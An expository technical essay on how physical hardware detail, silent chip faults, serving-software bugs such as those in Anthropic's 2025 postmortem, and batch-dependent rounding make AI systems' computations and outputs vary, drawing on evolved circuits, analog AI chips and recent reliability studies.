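### Why the logic diagram did not predict the behaviour

A logic diagram shows a circuit's gates, the function each computes and the wires that join them. It represents every signal as a 0 or a 1. A real gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages, and it has delays, capacitances and physical neighbours that the diagram leaves out.

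The genetic algorithm scored each circuit by the voltage at the output pin of a physical chip, without using the diagram. A mutation that improved the voltage by changing an unintended capacitance therefore scored as well as one that improved the logic. Over thousands of generations, the algorithm kept whatever worked on that chip, and the resulting circuit depended on physical details that no one had written down.

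Thompson and Layzell simulated the final circuit with many different delays and capacitances, but the simulation never distinguished the tones. Rebuilding the circuit from separate small chips didn't work either. They also went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. Its immediate predecessor did not respond, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed such things as the source of an input that a cell didn't use. Nobody could have predicted from the diagrams which circuit would respond.

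The full 1,800-bit string distinguishes the two circuits, but it isn't enough to predict their behavior either, because the same string gave different results in different places. A forecaster would also have needed a description of that piece of silicon. Thompson observes that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it.

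### How digital design keeps physical detail out

Engineers avoid these equations by making most physical detail irrelevant, partly through thresholds. In TTL, a long-established family of 5-volt logic chips, a gate that sends a 0 must keep its output at or below 0.4 volts, while the gate that receives it must treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. Interference of up to 0.4 volts therefore has no effect. The receiving gate then sends out a clean signal, so the disturbance doesn't travel further. Analog circuits don't restore the signal this way, so errors accumulate. If each of 100 analog stages adds an independent error of 1 per cent, the total error is typically about 10 per cent.

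Thresholds help only if the gates have time to settle. Signals arrive at different moments, and a gate's output may flicker until all its inputs have arrived. Most digital designs handle this with a clock. Signals that loop back to an earlier part of the circuit take effect only at a tick, and the designers space the ticks widely enough for the slowest path to finish. Each gate's exact delay then doesn't matter as long as it stays within a limit. Thompson's chip had ordinary gates, but he imposed no clock and let loops run freely, so the exact delays could affect the result.

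A stored bit can still flip, for example when a particle strikes a memory cell, and error-correcting codes guard against this. The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy flips independently with probability $p$, the vote is wrong with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million. Computer memory uses codes that need fewer extra bits. These commonly add 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, and they can correct any single flipped bit and detect any two.

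These methods let people predict a program's behaviour without knowing which chip will run it. They work only within the limits the designers allowed for, and a defective chip can still compute wrong results.

### Circuits evolved for varied conditions

Thompson wanted to keep the efficiency of unconstrained evolution without tying each circuit to one chip. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly on the others.

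Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, took the final population of the tone experiment and continued its evolution on five chips held at the extremes of the conditions the circuit was supposed to tolerate. Some robustness emerged in four of the five cases. The program had no rules for building a robust circuit, and success under the tested conditions did not guarantee success under every condition in between.

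In a later experiment, described in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) again tested candidate circuits under varied conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that a circuit could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock, and this time a digital simulation reproduced the real circuit's behaviour exactly. The circuit's signals were still full of brief fluctuations that a human designer would avoid. A clock and varied test conditions seem to have been enough to push the search towards a circuit that a digital description could predict, even though no one had required it to be digital.

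### Mortal computation

The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton has argued that dependence on a particular device may be worth accepting. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he calls ordinary software immortal because a copy of a program or a set of weights can run on another machine if the original machine is destroyed. In what he calls mortal computation, the hardware varies between devices in unknown ways, and each device learns weights that suit its own peculiarities. Those weights are of little use on any other device, so what a device has learned is lost when it breaks.

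The attraction is cheaper, more energy-efficient hardware. A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching many transistors fully on or off. An analog chip can store a weight as a conductance, which is a measure of how easily current flows through a component, and represent an input as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through each component is the product of the two, and the currents in a shared wire add themselves:

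$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

Here $V_i$ are the inputs, $G_{ij}$ the stored weights and $I_j$ the outputs. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of this same sum of products.

The usual training method, backpropagation, is awkward on such hardware because it needs an accurate model of what the network computed in order to work out how each weight contributed to the error. Hinton's alternative runs the network twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond more strongly to the real data and more weakly to the false. The method can therefore work even if nobody knows exactly what happens inside a layer. Hinton tested it only in software, on small image-recognition tasks, and did not establish how well it would scale.

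He also suggests distillation as a way to pass on what a device has learned. A second device can train on the first one's answers, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers, until it responds in much the same way. Distillation transfers the behaviour approximately but does not copy the weights, so predicting the second device requires testing it separately.

### Neural networks on analog chips

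Some present hardware comes close to Hinton's idea. Neuromorphic chips imitate aspects of the nervous system. Several are fully digital, but the BrainScaleS system, built at Heidelberg, uses analog circuits as neurons. In 2017 Sebastian Schmitt and colleagues trained a network in software and transferred it to BrainScaleS, where it lost accuracy because the analog neurons differed from the ideal ones and from each other. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by training the network for a few dozen more rounds with activity recorded from the hardware, which fitted the weights to that particular machine.

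Most companies would rather train a model once and sell it on many chips. Phase-change memory, one of the main candidates for analog AI, shows why this is hard. Writing a conductance never hits the target exactly, reading it adds noise, and the stored value drifts according to roughly

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

With a drift exponent $\nu$ of 0.05, a conductance measured one minute after writing would fall by about 30 per cent within a day. The components drift by different amounts, so multiplying the chip's outputs by a single correction factor leaves some error. When Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five such chips in 2023, the word error rate was about 9.3 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent in software.

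Julian Büchel and colleagues proposed a remedy for language models in *Analog Foundation Models* (2025). They simulated the noise of phase-change hardware and found that ordinary models lost more accuracy than they would on a digital chip with weights rounded to 4 bits. They then retrained the models on text generated by the originals, while adding random noise to the weights and limiting extreme values. Under noise, the retrained models, including a version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs to each layer, but still somewhat worse than the full-precision originals.

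This is another form of Thompson's remedy. Schmitt's group fitted the weights to one machine, while Büchel's group trained the model to tolerate a range of disturbances so that its general behaviour would carry over from chip to chip. Its exact outputs may still differ, because noise, like rounding, can change which of two nearly tied words the model chooses.

### Copying, resetting and rerunning

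In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether physical detail could make a system unpredictable even in principle. He starts with digital programs. People can copy a program's complete state, run the copy to see what it does, then restore the original state and run it again. This lets them predict the program, at least if they also control its inputs. If the program uses random numbers, they can still learn the probability of each outcome.

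Perhaps nobody could do this with a brain. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies arbitrary unknown states. Two quantum states have an overlap $c$, which is 0 if a measurement can tell them apart perfectly and 1 if they are identical. Physical processes in an isolated system leave the overlap unchanged. A machine that made a second copy of each state would change the overlap from $c$ to $c^2$, so it could work only if $c = c^2$, which means $c$ is 0 or 1. A machine can therefore copy states that are perfectly distinguishable, as the 0s and 1s in a computer are in practice, but not states that partly overlap.

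If a brain amplifies such uncopyable detail until it affects what a person does, a copy of the brain would lack that detail, and running the copy would not reveal the person's next decision. Quantum chance alone is not enough for Aaronson's purposes, because physicists can calculate its probabilities, as they do for the decay of radium. He speculates that some quantum states have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe, and that nobody could assign probabilities to them even in principle.

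The main objection is that the uncopyable detail may make no difference. Brains are warm and noisy, and neurons may average out microscopic events much as logic gates suppress interference. An accurate copy of the neurons and their connections might then predict a person as well as anything could. Aaronson treats this as an empirical question and accepts that his proposal would fail if neuroscientists found a clean digital layer in the brain. Even if they find no such layer, the amplified detail may be ordinary noise with stable probabilities. No direct evidence exists for the special states his proposal needs.

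Thompson's circuit amplified physical detail, but it is not a system of Aaronson's kind. The detail was most likely ordinary capacitance and delay, which engineers could measure with good enough instruments. Thompson also reset the chip before every test, and the circuit behaved the same way each time, although he couldn't copy it reliably to another chip.

Present digital AI is on the predictable side of Aaronson's line. Companies copy the same weights to thousands of machines, and an engineer can save a model's complete state and run it again. (Hinton's term "mortal" refers to weights that are useless on other hardware, although a few writers have applied it to language models on the grounds that their runs cannot be repeated.) A model that drew random numbers from a device measuring physical noise would still be on the predictable side, because an engineer could record the numbers and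 feed them to the model a second time. Aaronson discusses a similar case, a digital AI that gets its unpredictable bits from a gerbil in a box, and points out that the gerbil remains a separate part that somebody could replace.

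## Faulty chips and compiler errors in training and serving

A digital chip normally returns the result its machine code calls for, because thresholds and clock ticks absorb small physical disturbances. Occasionally a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, and the program goes on to use it, which engineers call silent data corruption. It is rare on any single chip, but companies train large language models on ten thousand chips or more for weeks at a time. Bugs in compilers and server software can also produce wrong results on chips that work perfectly.

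### How a chip returns a wrong number

A particle from cosmic radiation can flip a stored bit or briefly disturb a signal. This kind of fault is transient, meaning it does no lasting damage and the next computation is correct.

Other faults are permanent, and *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes three origins for them. Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the maker's tests missed, some have a weak spot that fails early in use, and the rest wear out as current and electrical stress gradually change their transistors and wires.

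A permanent defect may hold one point in a circuit at 0 or 1 regardless of the input, or it may only slow a signal down. If ageing makes a path too slow for the clock, its signal can arrive after the tick, and the chip stores a wrong value. This depends on the voltage, clock speed, temperature and data, so a marginal circuit may pass a test and then fail under a heavier load.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40 per cent appeared about a year after the GPUs went into service. One GPU made errors in 32-bit multiplication only for inputs in certain ranges. Temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

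Error-correcting memory doesn't solve the problem. The usual codes can miss three or more flipped bits in a block, and they check only that memory returns what the program stored. If a faulty multiplier computes 6 × 7 as 46, the memory will store and return 46. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between the errors that the memory logged and the corruption in their GPUs. Occasionally the codes also fail on errors they should correct. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a stored number that changed by a single bit before the program read it back, an error that the code neither corrected nor reported.

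### What one flipped bit does

The damage depends mostly on which bit flips. A BF16 number with sign bit $s$, whose exponent bits spell the whole number $E$ and whose mantissa bits spell the whole number $m$, normally stands for

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right)$$

For 0.5, $s$ is 0, $E$ is 126 (01111110 in binary) and $m$ is 0. Flipping one bit gives these results:

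| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *TrainSDC* that flipping exponent bit $j$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor, with bits numbered from 0 at the low end. For the highest bit, number 7, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

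That bit is 0 in every number between -2 and 2, which includes most of the numbers in a neural network. Flipping it turns 1 into infinity, and turns any other number between 1 and 2 into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error can soon spread through the whole calculation. Engineers notice when that happens, but they can mistake a change from 0.5 to 0.504 for ordinary rounding.

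### How often large training runs meet such faults

Silent data corruption accounts for a small share of the known hardware failures in training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a report by Meta that training on 16,000 GPUs suffered a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

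The most recent figures come from Lei and colleagues, who ran a checking program alongside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. The true rate may be higher, since the program checked some operations only part of the time and others not at all. Other methods found one more faulty GPU.

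Every incident the team confirmed came from a lasting hardware fault. Errors on the same GPU occurred seconds to days apart. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later. On another, the team repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times and estimated an error rate of about two in a billion. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity.

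### Training on machines with real faults

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the order of operations fixed. All the healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a fault.

A training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, a list of how much each weight contributed to the prediction error. In the first experiment, the team compared the two machines after every block of the network and overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. The share of wrong values in one type of calculation ranged from below one in a hundred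 trillion on the best of the twelve to about 2.9 per cent on the worst. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were off by more than 100 times the correct value.

In the second experiment, the team reset the weights only at the end of each training step, so errors could build up within a step. The largest gradient error was 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size, and on most machines the error stayed below 2 per cent.

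The third experiment let the errors accumulate over a whole period of training. The loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights began to drift too. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault only moves training onto a different path, and that the training process itself then widens the gap.

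They also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, by training it further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine. Some of their answers differed from that model's, but no more than if it had been fine-tuned again on healthy hardware with another random seed.

In these cases the fault changed the model that training produced without making it noticeably worse. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't measure whether the new model has different tendencies, such as refusing more requests. But the comparison with seeds gives no sign that the fault changed the model more than the choice of seed does, and engineers already accept that variation.

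The damage was much worse on one machine, where the loss shot up near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model answered none of the questions in one set correctly. Guessing would have scored better, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. It had lost ability but showed no sign of a new tendency. The loss spiked similarly on two other machines, but earlier, and training recovered.

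The design probably overstates how visible such faults are in practice, because each model ran entirely on a faulty machine, whereas in a large training run one bad machine works alongside many good ones. The measurements also affected how often errors occurred, because frequent comparisons left the chips less busy. One machine that rarely made errors during frequent comparisons made them at every step when the team compared results less often.

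### Injecting faults on purpose

Researchers who can't get faulty chips, or who want to control where the fault occurs, deliberately corrupt numbers on working chips. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. They flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix-multiplication instructions and restored them afterwards.

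In a test on the smallest model, faults were injected in one of every ten training steps. Faults in the three highest exponent bits caused NaN values, and faults in the next two raised the loss by more than the normal variation between seeds. Flipping the sign bit or a mantissa bit had no measurable effect. Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. The overall size of the gradient, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs, all with faults in the backward pass.

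Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent faults. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 chip and recorded the resulting error patterns. They then carried out 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million weights, replaying the error patterns that the chip's own checks would miss. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which had a simulated fault that affected between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the training steps.

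Between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended with normal perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The fault-free value was 28.54, and Tyagi and colleagues counted anything within 1 per cent of it as unchanged, since repeated fault-free runs varied by up to that much. For the smaller model, the outcomes were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
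|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the runs that finished had very similar perplexities, but it also crashed most often. An engineer may still prefer a crash to unnoticed damage that makes the model worse, because a crash is easy to notice and to undo by returning to a saved copy of the model.

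They attribute the extra crashes in BF16 and FP8 to a narrower range of representable numbers. That can't be right for BF16, which has a wider range than FP16. A more likely explanation is that a flipped bit can produce a much larger number in BF16. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768 in FP16 but 1.7 × 10³⁸ in BF16, where a further multiplication can easily overflow.

Faults that occurred in 1 per cent of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. When a fault occurred at every step in FP16, the median run's perplexity was still almost normal, at 28.58, but the worst 5 per cent of runs ended at about 192 or higher. Some runs settled at a worse loss without ever producing a NaN. In others the loss looked normal while the weights drifted. Some models with near-normal perplexity were still less accurate than fault-free models on two language tests, so the faults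 had probably reduced their ability.

Tyagi's results differ from those of Altenbernd and colleagues on where faults do harm. In Tyagi's runs, corrupting the gradients of the weights did little damage, while corrupting the forward pass, or the gradients that one layer passes back to another, did more. The difference in hardware may explain part of the disagreement. Tyagi's runs averaged weight gradients across 16 GPUs, which reduced the faulty GPU's influence to a sixteenth, while Altenbernd's used a single GPU. Averaging helps with moderate errors, but an error of 10³⁸ is still enormous after being divided by 16.

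To test whether the damage lasts, Xia and colleagues injected transient faults into two models with about 130 million weights, corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time in 1 per cent of the training steps. They recorded the largest increase in loss during training and the increase that remained at the end, and compared both with the differences between fault-free runs.

The two measures ranked the faults differently, most clearly in the attention step. This step computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Comparing queries with keys determines how heavily the network draws on each position in the text, and the values are the information it draws. Corrupted values caused large jumps in the loss that faded as training went on. Corrupted queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but caused the largest increases by the end of training.

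This is because the formula that converts the comparisons into weightings always makes them add up to 1, so even a huge error in a query can't produce a huge output. The error instead makes the network draw on the wrong parts of the text, and the gradients then adjust the network's weights on that basis. Engineers who look only for sudden jumps in the loss would miss the faults that do the most lasting damage.

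### What injected faults can and cannot show

Injecting errors lets researchers choose the bit, place and time of each one and repeat the experiment thousands of times, whereas Ma's team had to work with whichever machines had failed. Injection is therefore better for finding out which errors matter, such as those in exponent bits or in queries and keys.

Fault-injection experiments are weak evidence of how often real training produces a damaged model. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests and acknowledge that their faults are more frequent than those reported from large training systems. Every BF16 run in Tyagi's study had a faulty GPU, and the researchers chose how often its fault occurred, so the 26.9 per cent of runs that crashed is not an estimate of how often real runs crash.

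The type of fault matters too. Xia studied transient faults, while all of ByteDance's confirmed incidents came from lasting defects. Tyagi's error patterns are more realistic, but whether a fault strikes at each step is random, whereas on real chips it can depend on the numbers being multiplied. Altenbernd's team corrupted only 16-bit matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication, and all four made errors in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic but handled 16-bit numbers correctly. Lei's team did find a GPU with a fault in 16-bit matrix multiplication, but such faults may not be typical.

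### Catching a faulty chip

A matrix multiplication can be checked without repeating all of it. If $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The left side adds up each row of the product. The right side adds up each row of $B$ first and then multiplies by $A$, which takes far less work than computing the full product. In exact arithmetic, if the two sides disagree, some number is wrong. On a real computer, rounding nearly always makes them disagree slightly, and this can hide a fault. Lei and colleagues found that an error had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected with BF16 sums than with FP32 sums.

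The program therefore uses FP32 for the check, repeats any suspicious calculation and compares the results bit by bit. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice. The program slowed training by only 0.86 per cent. The method depends on run-to-run determinism, because without it a mismatch would not point to a fault.

Zheng and colleagues also rely on determinism. They take the training steps that led to a problem, replay them with the same data on different groups of GPUs, and look for the group whose results differ. They report that standard tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs because the tests don't use the numbers and operations that trigger the fault. Keeping the order of operations fixed changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 per cent.

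Without such tools, engineers usually blame the software first. In one of Zheng's cases, a chip corrupted a table that assigned pieces of text to parts of a model. The program later crashed at a correct line of code, with an error message about mismatched sizes. Engineers can also mistake a software bug for a faulty chip. One alarm from Lei's program turned out to come from a bug in the training software, which had written data outside its own area of memory.

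### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Software can also corrupt a finished model's answers even when every chip works properly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September of that year. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The bugs were in the systems that serve the models, not in the weights. In Fresco and Primiero's terms, these were errors of design rather than operational malfunctions.

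The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic describes the answers as degraded and reports no new pattern of behaviour in them.

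The second bug, a faulty configuration of the TPU servers on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some computer code contained obvious syntax errors. Because the configuration caused these errors, they don't show that the model had acquired a preference for Thai.

The third bug involved the compiler that translates programs into machine code for TPUs. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler was allowed to convert some operations to FP32 to save time, so two operations could rank different tokens as most probable.

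For example, suppose the highest probability is 0.4010 in FP32, which rounds to about 0.4004 in BF16. If one step finds the maximum in FP32 and a second keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, the second step removes the most probable token.

This conversion was the compiler's intended behaviour, so the engineers rewrote their own code to handle it. In late August 2025 they deployed the new version and removed the old workaround, which had also been hiding a real compiler bug. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with an approximate method that was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled method returned completely wrong results. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

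Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Of the three bugs, this one could most easily have changed what the system did. In the customer-service example from the beginning, if the software drops the order lookup at a temperature of 1 and rescales the remaining probabilities, escalation becomes the most likely step, at 56 per cent, and refusal rises from 2 to 5 per cent. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the model had become more cautious, although its weights and logits had not changed. Anthropic reports only lower quality, and its engineers were not measuring tendencies of this kind.

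The company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of servers first, but these usual tests didn't catch the bugs. The scores varied too much from run to run to reveal an intermittent fault, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could be right despite a wrong token. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations where users had seen problems.

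Anthropic discovered the problems through user complaints, which it couldn't distinguish from normal feedback when they began in early August. By the end of the month there were enough to start an investigation. The engineers corrected the routing, reversed the faulty configuration and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed. They also developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the servers that customers use, since tests run elsewhere could not have revealed that requests were going to the wrong machines.

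## Language models that answer differently at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same question at temperature zero, even on servers whose chips and software work as intended. This setting involves no random draw, so the answers should be identical.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines described an experiment in which Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are true. Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have later split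 into at least 72.

### How a busy server changes a word

A server processes requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is at that moment. The batch size affects how the GPU does its sums. A GPU has many cores that work at the same time, and small programs called kernels divide the work among them. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. When the batch is small, that plan would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split one long sum between several cores and then add up their partial totals. It may also switch to a hardware instruction that suits small batches. Both changes alter the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

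Thinking Machines showed with a matrix multiplication that the result for one row can depend on how many rows are processed together. The code multiplied one row of numbers by a large matrix, first on its own and then as one of 2,048 rows. In exact arithmetic the other rows make no difference. On the GPU, the two results for the same row differed by as much as 1,669, and running the test again gave the same discrepancy. The example used extreme numbers, and each value in the result was the sum of 4,096 products of up to a million, so the differences in a real network are far smaller.

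Such a difference can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a model answering the same question on two differently configured systems. On one, the most likely next token was "know" at 49.75 per cent, followed by "have" at 43.91 per cent. On the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the logits, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. A single rounding step therefore probably decided which word the model wrote.

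### The explanation from thread timing

A more familiar explanation is timing inside the chip. Each core may add its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, which is called an atomic add. The order of additions then depends on which core finishes first, and this can change between two runs with identical inputs. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation and write that thread scheduling determines the order. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) also mention thread scheduling in *Beyond Reproducibility*.

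Thinking Machines accepts that atomic adds make results vary, but reports that a trained language model usually uses none when generating text. The model's kernels combine partial totals in a fixed order, with almost no loss of speed. A few other routines still use atomic adds, including a common one for the backward pass in training.

In both accounts, the order of additions affects the rounding, and a rounding difference can change the chosen word when the top candidates are nearly tied. The accounts differ on why the order changes. Yuan's experiments don't support the timing explanation over the other one, because they varied the batch size and the type and number of GPUs. Each of these changes makes the software arrange its sums differently, even if every configuration repeats its own results exactly.

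A better test is to repeat the same request alone on the same machine. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) nearly did this in *The Silent Hyperparameter* when comparing inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate text with it. They ran five models at temperature zero, one request at a time, with twelve different seeds, which shouldn't matter when there is no random draw. For two of the engines, SGLang and Ollama, every model's scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding were the same across all twelve seeds within each engine. This suggests that thread timing doesn't regularly change the sums.

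The scores from vLLM, another popular engine, did vary for at least three of the models, by up to about 2.6 points. The engine handled one request at a time, so other users' requests can't have caused the variation. One possible cause is prefix caching, in which an engine stores its results for a piece of text and reuses them when the same text appears again. Pape and colleagues list it among the sources of differences between engines.

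### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines removed the variation by writing batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for a request however many others the server processes with it. To do this, the kernels must perform the same additions in the same order for each request, whatever the batch size. Only three kinds of operation in the network add up many numbers: matrix multiplication, attention, and a normalisation step that rescales the numbers between layers. For normalisation and matrix multiplication, the simplest remedy is to divide the work the same way for every batch, even if this leaves some cores idle. As a result, the company's matrix multiplication was about 20 per cent slower than that of Nvidia's standard library.

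Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums run over all the text so far. An ordinary kernel splits each sum into enough pieces to keep the cores busy. For a text of 1,000 positions, it might use four pieces of 250, or two of 500 at a busier moment. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size at 256 instead, so it always splits this text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

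The pieces must also begin at the same places whether the server has just computed the earlier text or has it in storage. Suppose a server has 80 positions in storage and 48 new ones, and handles them in blocks of 32. It needs five blocks if it handles the two groups separately (three for the stored positions and two for the new ones), but only four if it handles all 128 together, which changes the order of additions.

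With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model on one GPU wrote 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. The company then reduced the 55 seconds to 42 by improving the attention kernel.

### How far test scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and repeated this in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, across the 12 combinations.

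| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

(The paper prints some of the zeros as numbers like 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which are rounding errors themselves.)

The two DeepSeek models varied most, partly because they are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A longer text has more places where two tokens are nearly tied and the model's choice between them can change from run to run.

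The standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three questions, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.33 points. On MATH500, a much larger set of problems, the same model's score in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, even though the configurations gave different texts for more than 90 per cent of the problems.

Yuan's team also tested the models at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs per question on AIME. For every model, the averages had a standard deviation below 1 point across configurations. Rounding can make a comparison based on one run unreliable, but these results give no sign that some configurations make a model much better at mathematics.

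FP32 helps because its rounding differences are so small that they rarely change the outcome of a near-tie. Even so, 2.2 per cent of the MATH500 problems produced different texts in FP32. FP32 also needs about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use. LayerCast uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of the problems produced different texts with it.

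Batch-invariant kernels can make results match to the last bit, but only when the chip type and software setup stay the same. Higher precision makes results more alike, including across different chips and GPU counts, but doesn't guarantee that any of them will match.

### Similar variation on four types of chip

Fu and colleagues looked at the probabilities of tokens instead of the finished text. They ran a question 50 times, each time in a batch with different, randomly chosen questions. They tested four models on three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, the A6000 and the H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910. They compared the runs only up to the first token that differed, so that the model was always continuing the same text.

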